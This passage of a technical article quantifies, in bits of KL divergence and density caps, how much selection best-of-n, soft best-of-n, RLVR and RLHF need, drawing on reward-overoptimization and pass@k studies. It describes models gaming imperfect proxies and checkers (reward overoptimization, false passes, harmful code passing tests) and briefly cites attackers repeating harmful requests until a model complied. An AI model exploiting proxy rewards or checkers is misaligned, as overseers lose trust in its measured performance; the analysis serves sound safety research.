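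Gui and colleagues show that exponential tilting by the quantile u, instead of the score, has the highest win rate for a given KL divergence, assuming that outputs don't repeat. The win rate of best-of-n is within one percentage point of this maximum at every n. The gap is largest at n = 2, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of the time and tilting by u with the same divergence wins 67.6%.

The gap is small because best-of-n is a form of tilting. Its density n·u^(n−1) equals n·e^((n−1)·log u), which is tilting by the logarithm of the quantile u with strength n − 1. Near the top of the ranking, log u is almost the same as u − 1, so the two tilts closely resemble each other. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) also compares the densities of best-of-n and tilting to relate the two methods.

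A high win rate shows that outputs beat the base distribution, but not by how much. Best-of-n does less well when measured by average score than by win rate. In the example with standard normal scores, reaching an average score of +2 takes about 27 draws.

| Method | KL divergence | Density cap | Average number of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential tilting | 2.89 bits | no limit | no direct way to sample |
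| Best-of-27 | 3.37 bits | 4.75 bits | 27 |
| Top 5.8% | 4.11 bits | 4.11 bits | 17 |

Best-of-27 uses less KL divergence than quantile selection, but it has the higher cap because it raises the probability of the very best outputs more than that of outputs just above the threshold. The cap matters for harm, and the earlier limit of 3.3 bits, which allows a tenfold increase in probability, restricts designers to at most 10 draws. Best-of-10 averages 1.54, compared with 1.75 for drawing from the top tenth.

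The figure of 17 draws for quantile selection assumes that the designers already know the threshold and keep drawing until an output passes it. Beirami and colleagues call this method *rewind-and-repeat*. They found that it raises the reward more for a given amount of compute, while best-of-n has a better win rate for a given KL divergence. At a KL divergence of 1.84 nats, rewind-and-repeat wins 92.0% of the time, compared with 94.1% for best-of-16.

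Best-of-n can fall further short of the best curve when scores are uneven. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun et al., 2025) gives an example with three outputs, which have base probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5% and scores of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-10 has an average score of 0.42, while tilting with the same KL divergence reaches 0.53. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, so much of its divergence comes from making the middle output more likely, even though that output is hardly better than the worst. It comes close to the best curve only at about 50 draws, when it nearly always returns the top output.

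### Soft best-of-n

Verdun and colleagues propose *soft best-of-n*, which takes the size of the scores into account. It draws n outputs and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ·s), where s is the output's score and λ is the strength of selection. At λ = 0 the method reproduces the base distribution, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n.

With λ fixed, more draws bring the result closer to exponential tilting. For scores between 0 and 1, Verdun and colleagues bound the KL divergence of the tilted distribution from the soft best-of-n distribution by sinh²(λ/2)/n. The gap therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and they prove that no better rate is possible in general. But sinh²(λ/2) grows roughly as e^λ/4, so strong selection may need many draws. At λ = 4.5, which roughly matches best-of-10 in the three-output example, the bound requires about 2,200 draws to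 guarantee a gap of at most 0.01 nats.

The simple formula in n no longer gives the divergence from the base distribution, since λ also matters. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, show how to bound it with only the selection probabilities p₁ to pₙ of the outputs in each batch. For every batch, calculate

log n + Σ pᵢ · log pᵢ

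and average over many batches. If four drafts have selection probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, for example, that batch contributes 0.64 bits. The average is never below the true divergence of soft best-of-n, and it exceeds the divergence of tilting at the same λ by less than 1 bit. A numerical search suggested that the real excess may be no more than about 0.15 nats.

Phan and colleagues tested the bound on a model with eight possible outputs, where they could calculate the exact divergence. They varied whether the high rewards went to common outputs or rare ones. The bound stayed close to the exact value in each case. An older bound, which depends only on n, λ and the range of the rewards, gave the same value every time.

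Soft best-of-n also has a safety advantage over tilting. It can only return one of its n draws, so its density cap is at most log₂ n bits. This holds even for normally distributed scores, for which tilting has no finite cap.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, suggest randomizing n instead. Their *best-of-Poisson* method draws a number from a Poisson distribution, adds one, and runs ordinary best-of-n with that many outputs. When scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it reaches the same average score as tilting with at most 0.007 nats more divergence. Designers can give any score this distribution by replacing it with its quantile, but they then optimize rank, as in Gui and colleagues' analysis, rather than the average of the original score.

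### Selecting in blocks

In *blockwise best-of-n*, designers have the model write n versions of the next passage, keep the best one and continue from there, instead of choosing among complete answers. This requires a way to score unfinished text, and the scoring can take a lot of compute. According to Beirami and colleagues, the method generally reaches a similar balance between reward and KL divergence with an n about ten times smaller than in ordinary best-of-n.

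Verdun and colleagues explain the saving with a simplified model in which an answer consists of independent parts and its score is the average of the parts' scores. Suppose an answer has 100 words, each good or bad with equal probability, and the target is 75% good words. About one answer in 3.5 million has at least 75 good words, so choosing among whole answers requires generating millions of them. Choosing the better of two candidates for each word also gives 75% good words on average, but requires generating only 200 words, the length of two answers.

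Word-by-word selection takes less computation than whole-answer selection, but it doesn't reduce the number of bits needed. Its KL divergence in this example is 18.9 bits, exactly the minimum for the target. Its density cap is 58 bits, because each good word becomes 1.5 times as likely and an answer with 100 good words becomes 1.5¹⁰⁰ times as likely. The cap for selecting among 3.5 million whole drafts is 22 bits.

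In general, both measures add up over blocks. Beirami and colleagues bound the KL divergence by the average number of blocks times (log n − (n − 1)/n). The density cap is at most log₂ n bits per block, since each block's probability can rise by at most a factor of n. An answer written in ten blocks with best-of-4 can therefore have a KL divergence of up to 9.2 bits and a cap of up to 20 bits. Choosing once among four complete answers gives at most 0.9 and 2 bits, so designers who record only n would miss the difference.

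### The sampling cost of a bit

Raising the density cap by one bit doubles the number of draws needed. Once n is large, each additional bit of KL divergence also roughly doubles it. OpenAI calculates that best-of-n would need about 60,000 draws to reach a KL divergence of 10 nats, or 14.4 bits.

Jermyn concludes in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that repeated sampling uses a lot of compute to gain few bits, and that training a bigger model for longer is probably a more competitive way to gain capability. His argument applies most strongly to demanding targets. The first few bits take little compute, and OpenAI reports that even best-of-4 made people noticeably more likely to prefer *WebGPT*'s answers. The best-of-64 version did better than the one trained with reinforcement learning, though perhaps partly because it could browse many more websites.

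Designers can also do the extra sampling only during training. Gui and colleagues train a language model on the best and worst of n outputs so that it imitates best-of-n with a single draw. Their model achieved a high win rate with little change in the length of its answers. But the imitation is imperfect, so the model's divergence and density cap are no longer guaranteed to follow the formula in n.

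Measuring a curve up to n = 1,024 with 200 prompts and 5,120 draws per prompt (five times the largest n) requires about a million outputs, all of which need a gold reward score. This is one reason experiments use a reward model instead of human readers to provide the gold reward.

### Errors in reading the curve

The curve is least reliable at large n, because the estimate gives the output with the highest proxy score a weight of n/N, where N is the number of outputs drawn per prompt. With N = 1,000 and n = 500, a single output accounts for half of the estimate for its prompt. Averaging over many prompts reduces some of this noise. It's better to calculate the margin of error by resampling whole prompts than individual outputs, since all the outputs for one prompt share its difficulty. Even then, a noisy curve may cross the target by luck, so designers should check the smallest n at which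 it crosses on fresh prompts.

Extending the curve beyond the largest measured n is riskier, because performance there depends on outputs that may be missing from the sample. Suppose that true performance is 0 for the bottom half of outputs by proxy score, 1 from there up to the top 1%, 0 from there up to the top 0.01%, and 1 for the top 0.01%. The selected output's average performance is 0.49 with one draw and 0.92 with five. It falls to 0.06 with 500 draws and rises to 0.99 with 50,000. A measurement that stopped at n = 5 would show only a steady improvement.

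Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem stating that, for best-of-n and any bounded, non-negative true reward, average performance has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. This would rule out the example above, which has two turning points, so the theorem needs a further condition, such as that true performance changes direction at most once along the proxy ranking. Where that holds, designers can expect a curve that has started to fall to keep falling, but they cannot tell from a rising curve where the fall will begin.

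Averages over prompts can also hide prompts that need much more selection. Suppose grades are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, drafts average 7 on half of the prompts and 5 on the other half, and the proxy score is accurate. Best-of-4 raises the average by about 1 in each half, so the overall average rises from 6 to 7. If the target is 7, four draws and a cap of 2 bits appear to be enough for the task, although the hard prompts still average only 6 and would need 27 draws and 4.75 bits to reach 7. The easy prompts needed no selection.

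Designers who need every kind of prompt to reach the target should therefore measure a separate curve for each kind. They can then choose n for each kind, which avoids unnecessary draws and unnecessary exposure to harm on prompts that the model already answers well. The hardest kind determines whether the task fits within the budget.

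## How many bits does a pass-or-fail task need?

Some tasks can only be passed or failed. For example, a proof is either valid or invalid, and a program either passes all its tests or doesn't. For these tasks, designers can calculate the required bits from the *base success rate* p, which is the share of outputs from the base distribution that succeed, and the required success rate s.

### The price of a required success rate

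A density cap limits the probability of success in the same way as the probability of harm. Going from p to s therefore takes a factor of at least s/p:

required density cap = log₂(s/p)

A method meets this limit exactly if it multiplies the probability of every successful output by s/p and the probability of every failing output by (1 − s)/(1 − p). This method also has the least KL divergence, because favouring some successful outputs over others would add divergence without making success any likelier. Its divergence is the *binary divergence* between s and p:

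least KL = s·log₂(s/p) + (1 − s)·log₂[(1 − s)/(1 − p)]

Suppose a model proves a theorem in 1% of attempts and the task requires a success rate of 90%. The required cap is log₂ 90, or 6.5 bits, and the minimum KL divergence is 5.5 bits. Best-of-n sampling with a perfect checker fails only if all n attempts fail, which has probability 0.99ⁿ. This probability drops below 10% at 230 attempts.

Best-of-230 also has a cap of 6.5 bits and a KL divergence of 5.5 bits, as long as the checker treats all valid proofs alike. Using log₂ n would give a cap of 7.8 bits, and the usual formula in n would give a KL divergence of 6.4 bits. Both are too high because valid proofs tie with each other, so the correction by Beirami and colleagues is needed here.

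Someone who stops at the first valid proof, with a limit of 230 attempts, makes 90 attempts on average. This average equals the factor s/p exactly, for any p and any limit, so the required cap in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the average number of attempts.

| Base success rate | Cap for 90% success | Least KL for 90% success | Most draws needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.85 bits | 0.53 bits | 4 |
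| 10% | 3.17 bits | 2.54 bits | 22 |
| 1% | 6.49 bits | 5.51 bits | 230 |
| 0.1% | 9.81 bits | 8.50 bits | 2,302 |

Only the first two rows fit within the earlier budget of 3.3 bits. The second row takes up to 22 draws, although that budget seemed to allow only 10. Designers can use the extra draws if they know the base success rate is at least 10%. If they don't know the rate, they have to use log₂ n instead.

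### Why pooled success rates mislead

A benchmark usually reports one success rate for many problems. Suppose it has two problems, which a model solves in 50% and 0.1% of attempts. Reaching 90% takes 0.85 bits on the first and 9.8 bits on the second. The pooled success rate is about 25%, which suggests that reaching 90% takes 1.85 bits and eight draws. But with eight draws, the model solves the first problem 99.6% of the time and the second 0.8% of the time, for an average of 50%.

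Relaxing the target to an average of 90% over both problems barely reduces the number of bits needed. Even if the model always solves the first problem, it must solve the second 80% of the time, which takes 9.6 bits.

The pooled figure is still useful as a lower limit. If no problem's success rate rises by more than a factor of c, the average can't rise by more than that factor either. So if the average rises from 25% to 90%, at least one problem needed 1.85 bits or more.

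### Measured coverage curves

*Coverage*, or *pass@k*, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. It equals the success rate of best-of-k with a perfect checker. For a problem with C successes in N attempts, the earlier estimate for best-of-n simplifies to

pass@k = 1 − C(N − C, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) again counts the ways to choose b items from a. One success in four attempts gives a pass@2 of 50%, for example, because three of the six possible pairs include it.

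*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) measured coverage on five sets of math and programming problems. It used 10,000 attempts per problem on four of them and 250 on the fifth, SWE-bench Lite, which consists of real bugs in software projects. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt and 56% with 250. On competitive programming problems, Gemma-2B, a small Google model, went from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. By the pooled limit, the first gain took at least 1.8 bits on some problem and the second at least 8.5.

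They also plotted coverage against the logarithm of the number of attempts for models of the same family, and the curves had similar shapes but different horizontal positions. A stronger model in a family therefore needs fewer attempts by roughly the same factor at every level of coverage. If that factor is 8, the stronger model needs about 3 fewer bits, whether the target coverage is low or high.

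The curves often rise slowly. Brown and colleagues found that the logarithm of coverage roughly follows a power law in k. This is surprising because the failure rate on any single problem with success rate p is (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains that repeated attempts soon solve the easier problems, so the remaining failures come increasingly from problems with very low success rates. The paper proves that the average failure rate falls as k^(−b) for large k when the density of problems with success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds.

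For example, suppose that success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that b = 1. The average failure rate after k attempts is then 1/(k + 1), so coverage of 90%, 99% and 99.9% takes 9, 99 and 999 attempts. A single problem with p = 50% would take only 4, 7 and 10. In general, halving the failure rate multiplies the number of attempts by 2^(1/b), which adds 1/b bits to log₂ k. If very hard problems are common, b is small and each halving takes many more attempts.

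Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed the exponential fall on individual problems, using 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests that attackers repeated until a model complied. For one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, the attackers' average failure rate fell faster than any power law. They succeeded on every request within their allotted attempts, so no group of very hard requests slowed the fall.

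Extending a coverage curve from a few attempts to many is risky for the same reason. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan et al., 2025) explains that a failure rate can be the sum of two power laws, and the one that dominates at first may not dominate later. Suppose the failure rate after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.25. Using only the first term, we would estimate that 99% coverage takes 90 attempts, but it actually takes just over 10,000.

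They recommend fitting a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, to the success rates of all the problems. The fit uses the raw counts of successes and attempts, and most of the attempts go to the problems that look hardest. They checked the predictions against 10,000 real attempts per problem, and their method did at least as well as earlier ones in every comparison. But a beta distribution gives every problem some chance of success, so it always predicts that coverage will eventually reach 100%. The method also assumes independent attempts, so it doesn't apply to systems that learn from earlier failures.

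### After no success in N attempts

If a model fails a task N times in a row, its success rate p may still be above zero, but we can estimate how high it could be. The probability of N straight failures is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/N at 95% confidence. After 1,000 failures, p is below about 0.3% at that confidence level, so guaranteed success needs at least log₂(1/0.003), or 8.4 bits. Each time N doubles without a success, this minimum rises by one bit.

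None of the eight Pythia models solved any of the competitive programming problems that Brown and colleagues gave them, even with 10,000 attempts per problem. Guaranteed success on any one of those problems would therefore need at least 11.7 bits. The confidence level applies to one problem at a time. If a model fails 1,000 times on each of 100 problems, an upper limit on its success rate that covers all of them at once is weaker, at about 0.76%, which means at least 7.0 bits.

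These figures are minimums, and no number of failed attempts can establish a maximum. Attempts may also fail because the checker is faulty. Llama-3-70B-Instruct gave no answer that was marked correct in 10,000 attempts at one school mathematics problem, and Brown and colleagues found that the answer key was wrong.

### Does reinforcement learning only concentrate existing success?

Designers can also use a checker during training. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a model attempts problems, a program checks its answers, and training makes outputs like the successful ones more likely. The trained model often succeeds on its first attempt where the base model needed many. Researchers disagree about whether the trained model can also solve problems that the base model could not.

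Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to produce correct answers it could already produce. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition mathematics problems. Success on those problems with one attempt rose from 9.9% to 42.5%, but coverage, the share of problems solved at least once, fell from 67.2% to 64.3% with 256 attempts. On 30 problems from a 2024 competition, a trained version of the same model solved 19, and the base model solved those 19 and 4 more. Training on a stronger model's written solutions, however, raised coverage at every number of attempts.

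*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison question by question, with 1,024 to 16,384 attempts on each. One trained model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, solved 48 questions that its base model never solved and lost 175 that the base model had solved. Both solved 2,388. A question with a low success rate can enter or leave these counts by luck, but luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses. On a hard graph-colouring task, training raised success with one attempt from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts.

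Smaller studies support the same conclusion. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a model solved only after training. Before training, the model got all 29 wrong when it always chose the most likely next word, but with random sampling it solved each of them within 64 attempts. Longer training did modestly improve reasoning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed the model's final outputs but left its internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged.

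*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) offers an explanation for the lost coverage. It models training as exponential tilting over a set of strategies that the model uses on all problems. Making one strategy more likely makes the others less likely, which lowers the success rate on any problem that only the others can solve. Suppose there are ten problems, and strategy A always solves the first nine but never the tenth, while strategy B always solves the tenth but none of the others. A base model that uses each strategy half the time succeeds in 50% of attempts. If training raises the use of A to 99%, the average rises to 89%, but success on the tenth problem drops from 50% to 1%. With ten attempts per problem, the base model solves 99.9% of the problems on average and the trained model solves 91%.

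Reaching a 90% success rate on the tenth problem now takes 6.5 bits, measured from the trained model, instead of 0.85. Liu proves that success on some problem must always fall when each strategy is the only way to solve some problems. The loss is avoidable if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) adds that repeated attempts help most on borderline problems, which a model solves only occasionally, so losing the ability to solve them makes a model worse for search even as its average improves.

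Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) dispute the measurements in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, arguing that coverage counts correct answers that a model reached by faulty reasoning. They used another language model to judge the reasoning and counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By this standard, the trained model outperformed its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

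Lucky answers probably don't explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and for 24 of them found at least one solution with sound reasoning. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. Requiring sound reasoning as well as a correct answer can still raise the bit count, by 3.3 bits if only a tenth of a model's correct answers come from sound reasoning.

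*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that training does teach the model to solve new problems, but that training too much on problems it can already solve hides the gain. Restricting training updates to problems on which all eight attempts had failed raised coverage with 256 attempts above the base model's, while restricting them to problems with more successes could lower it.

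*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests how practice on solvable problems could help with unsolved ones. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, it solves the problem in 0.08% of attempts. If training on easier problems raises the rate per step to 95%, it succeeds in 36% of attempts. That improvement takes 0.44 bits of selection per step, or 8.8 bits for all 20 steps.

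In such a case both sides are partly right, because every step was common in the base model but the complete solution was too rare to find. Wu and colleagues observe that a language model ordinarily gives every possible output a nonzero probability. The dispute is therefore largely about how rare the solutions were, which log₂(s/p) measures. The requirement of log₂(s/p) bits applies to both training and sampling, because it depends only on the success rates before and after.

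If Yue and colleagues are right, designers can estimate the requirement by sampling from the base model. A problem that the model solves about once in 256 attempts needs about 8 bits for guaranteed success, and training reduces the number of samples needed but not the number of bits. If their critics are right, training can also reach problems whose base success rates are too low to measure. Those problems might need 15 or 20 bits, and with that much selection, a low harm rate in the base distribution guarantees very little. Designers would then have to treat the trained model as a new base distribution and measure its harm rate from scratch. They may have to do so in either case, since log₂(s/p) is only a minimum and training can make particular outputs far more likely than success requires.

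### When the checker makes mistakes

Most checkers sometimes accept a wrong output, which is called a *false pass*. Suppose that a checker accepts every correct output and a share f of the wrong ones. Among the outputs it accepts,

share that is correct = p / [p + (1 − p)·f]

If p and f are both 1%, only half of the accepted outputs are correct. More attempts make it more certain that something will pass, but they don't change this share, so they can't reach the 90% target. Reaching it would require a checker that accepts at most one in about 890 wrong outputs. Selecting an accepted output also makes each false pass, and any harmful program that passes its tests, about 50 times as likely as under the base distribution.

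False passes matter most on hard problems. With f at 0.1%, 99.9% of accepted outputs are correct if p is 50%, but only half are if p is 0.1%. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) let models of different strengths attempt programming problems from two sets until a solution passed the standard tests, then ran much more thorough tests on the solutions that had passed. Weaker models produced more false passes, and many of them could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model, even with unlimited attempts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) also found that less accurate models produced more false passes, on the same two sets of problems and a third.

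Stroebl and colleagues also studied when to stop making attempts. They counted a correct solution as a gain of 1 and a false pass as a loss of up to 8, with no penalty for the attempts themselves. The best number of attempts was often below 10, and for some weak models it was zero. If a false pass loses 4, for example, another attempt is worthwhile only when more than 80% of passes are correct. Each failure makes it more likely that the problem is hard, and passes on hard problems are less likely to be correct.

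Checkers also reject correct outputs. Of 122 competitive programming problems that Brown and colleagues examined, 35 had supposedly correct solutions that failed the tests. If a checker always rejects the same half of the correct outputs, the other half must become twice as likely to keep the pass rate the same, so the task needs one more bit. If it instead rejects half of the correct outputs at random, designers need twice as many attempts but no more bits.

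False rejections can be more common than false passes. An audit in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) found 28 defects in a set of software tests, of which 24 rejected correct work and 2 accepted incorrect work. The researchers had first blamed the model in all but one case. Further attempts can often make up for false rejections, but false passes limit the success rate regardless of the number of attempts.

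Many tasks have no automatic checker, so designers choose the most common answer or the one that a learned reward model scores highest. Brown and colleagues tried both on competition math problems with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct attempt) rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the selection method that improved most went only from 40.5% to 41.4% accuracy. The methods usually failed to pick out a correct answer even when the model had produced one.

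## What do reward-against-KL curves from RLHF show?

Generating dozens of outputs for every request takes a lot of compute, so developers usually train the model to produce good outputs on the first attempt. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and each training step makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers commonly subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the base distribution, to keep the model from producing answers that the reward model cannot score accurately.

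Training changes the model gradually, so each saved version gives one point on a performance-divergence curve. Researchers estimate each version's KL divergence using the answers it writes.

### The founding experiment

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as their gold model. They scored pairs of answers with it and always marked the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. They held back 10% of 100,000 such comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest.

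They then selected by each proxy's scores using both best-of-n and *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the model changes at each step. Most PPO runs had no penalty on divergence from the base distribution. The language model had 1.2 billion parameters and had already learned from human-written answers. The researchers scaled the gold reward so that base answers averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 1.

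With both methods, the gold reward first rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted the results well, with d standing for the square root of the KL divergence in nats:

best-of-n: gold reward = d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d · (α − β·log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and can change with the proxy. In the best-of-n formula, the gain, α·d, follows the square-root law that theory predicts for normally distributed scores. The loss, β·d², grows in proportion to the KL divergence, so it eventually outweighs the gain.

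Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results accurately. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to existing data. The reinforcement learning formula also extrapolated well from low to high divergence, but Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing data from the full range.

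The curves are smooth only because they average over many prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge" from 10 draws, which had a gold reward of 0.48. From 100 draws it picked an answer about a tornado (−0.34), and from 30,000 draws a description of a pothole (0.55).

### Peaks and the price of a target

Each formula has a single peak, at the point where its slope is zero. The slope of the best-of-n formula is α − 2β·d, so the peak is at d = α/2β:

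highest gold reward = α²/4β, at a KL divergence of α²/4β² nats

The slope of the reinforcement learning formula is α − β − β·log d, so its peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1):

highest gold reward = β · e^(α/β − 1), at a KL divergence of e^(2α/β − 2) nats

(A caption in the paper gives the highest best-of-n reward as α/2β, but that is the value of d at the peak.)

To find how much selection a target r requires with best-of-n, set d · (α − β·d) equal to r and solve for d. The smaller of the two solutions is

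d = [α − √(α² − 4β·r)] / 2β

and the required KL divergence is d² nats, or 1.44·d² bits. The larger solution lies beyond the peak, where the same reward takes more divergence. If r is above α²/4β, the square root has no real value and no amount of best-of-n selection by that proxy can reach the target. Designers then need a better proxy, a better base distribution or another method. The reinforcement learning formula has no equally simple solution, but a computer can solve it numerically.

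Gao and colleagues show their fitted constants only in graphs, so the table uses invented ones: α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, and α = 0.45 and β = 0.15 for reinforcement learning.

| Target gold reward | Best-of-n: KL divergence | Best-of-n: draws | Best-of-n: log₂ n | Reinforcement learning: KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 bits | 3 | 1.6 bits | 2.0 bits |
| 0.75 | 1.4 bits | 7 | 2.8 bits | 7.7 bits |
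| 0.9 | 2.7 bits | 17 | 4.1 bits | 16 bits |
| 1.0 | 5.8 bits | 148 | 7.2 bits | 28 bits |
| 1.1 | out of reach | – | – | 61 bits |

Targets near the peak require many more bits of selection. Best-of-n reaches half of its maximum gain with half a bit, but going from 90% to 100% of the maximum takes another 3 bits. Reaching 90% takes 17 draws, while reaching the maximum takes 148.

The earlier budget of 3.3 bits applies to the density cap and allows 10 draws, which give a gold reward of 0.83 in this example. For reinforcement learning, the curve can show that a target exceeds the budget but not that it fits, because the cap is at least as large as the KL divergence. A model with 7.7 bits of KL divergence has a cap of at least 7.7 bits, which is over the budget. A model with 2 bits of KL divergence might be within the budget or far above it.

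The formula for reinforcement learning is also unreliable for very small targets. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, which Gao and colleagues regard as unrealistic. It therefore probably understates the divergence needed for a small gain. They tried formulas with a finite slope at d = 0, but one extrapolated much worse and another needed an extra constant.

### What changes the curve

Larger proxies gave better curves. As the proxy grew, β fell smoothly for both methods, while α stayed almost the same for reinforcement learning. A small change in β can change the peak gold reward a lot, because β appears in the exponent of its formula. With α at 0.45, lowering β from 0.15 to 0.1125 raises the peak from 1.1 to 2.3.

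More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Collecting more comparisons helped more than repeating the same ones. Random guessing has a prediction error of 0.693 on the measure Gao and colleagues used. Training once on 2,000 comparisons reduced the error to 0.686, and training four times on the same 2,000 reduced it to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

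A recent paper combines the amount of data and the divergence in one formula. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), performance is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. Its experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies based on models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Once K exceeds a level set by log M, further selection gains nothing. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 doubles log M and so raises the highest reachable performance by only about 41%. Unlike the formulas of Gao and colleagues, this one levels off instead of falling, so it cannot show how much performance designers lose by selecting too far.

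A larger language model starts from a higher gold reward and gains less from selection, as the first section described. But the models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached almost the same KL divergence before gold reward began to fall, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same for both. Two model sizes are only weak evidence of a general rule.

Runs with different KL penalties followed the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence, and a stronger penalty only made them stop earlier on that curve. The penalty also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which could mislead designers about their progress. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

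They also estimate what designers could gain by training a new reward model on fresh comparisons partway through. Suppose that training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new proxy, and that α and β stay the same. Each round contributes (d/k) · [α − β·log(d/k)], so the total is

d · (α − β·log d + β·log k)

Splitting the distance d into k rounds would add β·d·log k to the gold reward. In the example above, reinforcement learning has a gold reward of 1.0 at d = 4.37, and splitting that distance into two rounds would raise it to 1.45. This estimate assumes that the distances add up from round to round, and it must fail if the rounds become too short.

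### Why reinforcement learning uses more KL divergence

The KL divergence of best-of-n grows only about as fast as log n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the model the previous step produced, so the changes accumulate. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

Much of that divergence may be unrelated to quality. Suppose an answer has 100 places where the model chooses between two equally good wordings, such as "do not" and "don't". If training shifts each choice from 50:50 to 90:10, it adds 0.53 bits of divergence per choice, or 53 bits in total. By contrast, best-of-16 can't exceed 4 bits, however long the answer is.

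This is why Gao and colleagues advise against comparing methods by KL divergence. Reinforcement learning and best-of-n look much more alike when the gold reward is plotted against the proxy score. At the same proxy score, reinforcement learning at first has a lower gold reward than best-of-n, but its gold reward peaks higher. A 3-bit requirement measured with best-of-n is therefore a poor guide to the divergence that a trained model will need.

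### Why true performance stalls or falls

Random noise in the proxy reduces the gain from selection. If the gold reward and the noise are independent and normally distributed, then

expected gain in gold reward = gain in proxy score × (variance of gold reward) / (variance of gold reward + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in the proxy score is real. This fraction stays the same however strong the selection is, so this kind of noise can slow the improvement but never reverse it.

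Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. They interpret α as reflecting noise and β as reflecting these failures, which fits their finding that larger proxies have a smaller β.

According to *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026), error in the proxy is necessary for overoptimization but not sufficient, because selection must also be strong enough for the damage to outweigh the improvement. The paper measures this error after converting the proxy and true rewards to ranks, since best-of-n selects the same output under any proxy that ranks outputs correctly. In its analysis and experiments, soft best-of-n, which sometimes picks a lower-scoring draw, reduced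 overoptimization, especially with poor proxies.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Noise can do more damage when extreme errors are common. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy score as true performance plus an error. They call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if its tail is thicker than any exponential, meaning that the probability of a value above x, multiplied by e^(tx), grows without limit for every positive t. The second section's example, with a tail of e^(−√x), is heavy-tailed.

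Their results depend on the kind of selection and on the tails.

| Selection | Error | Further conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence close to zero | Heavy-tailed, making the proxy score heavy-tailed | True performance is light-tailed | Some distributions have an arbitrarily high proxy score but almost no gain in true performance |
| Ever weaker KL penalty | Light-tailed | True performance is light-tailed, has no upper limit and is independent of the error; the score is continuous | True performance grows without limit |
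| Ever higher score threshold | Heavy-tailed and well-behaved | True performance is independent of the error, has a finite average and has a much lighter tail | True performance returns to the base average |
| Ever higher score threshold | Tail thinner than any exponential | True performance is independent of the error, has a finite average and has no upper limit | True performance grows without limit |

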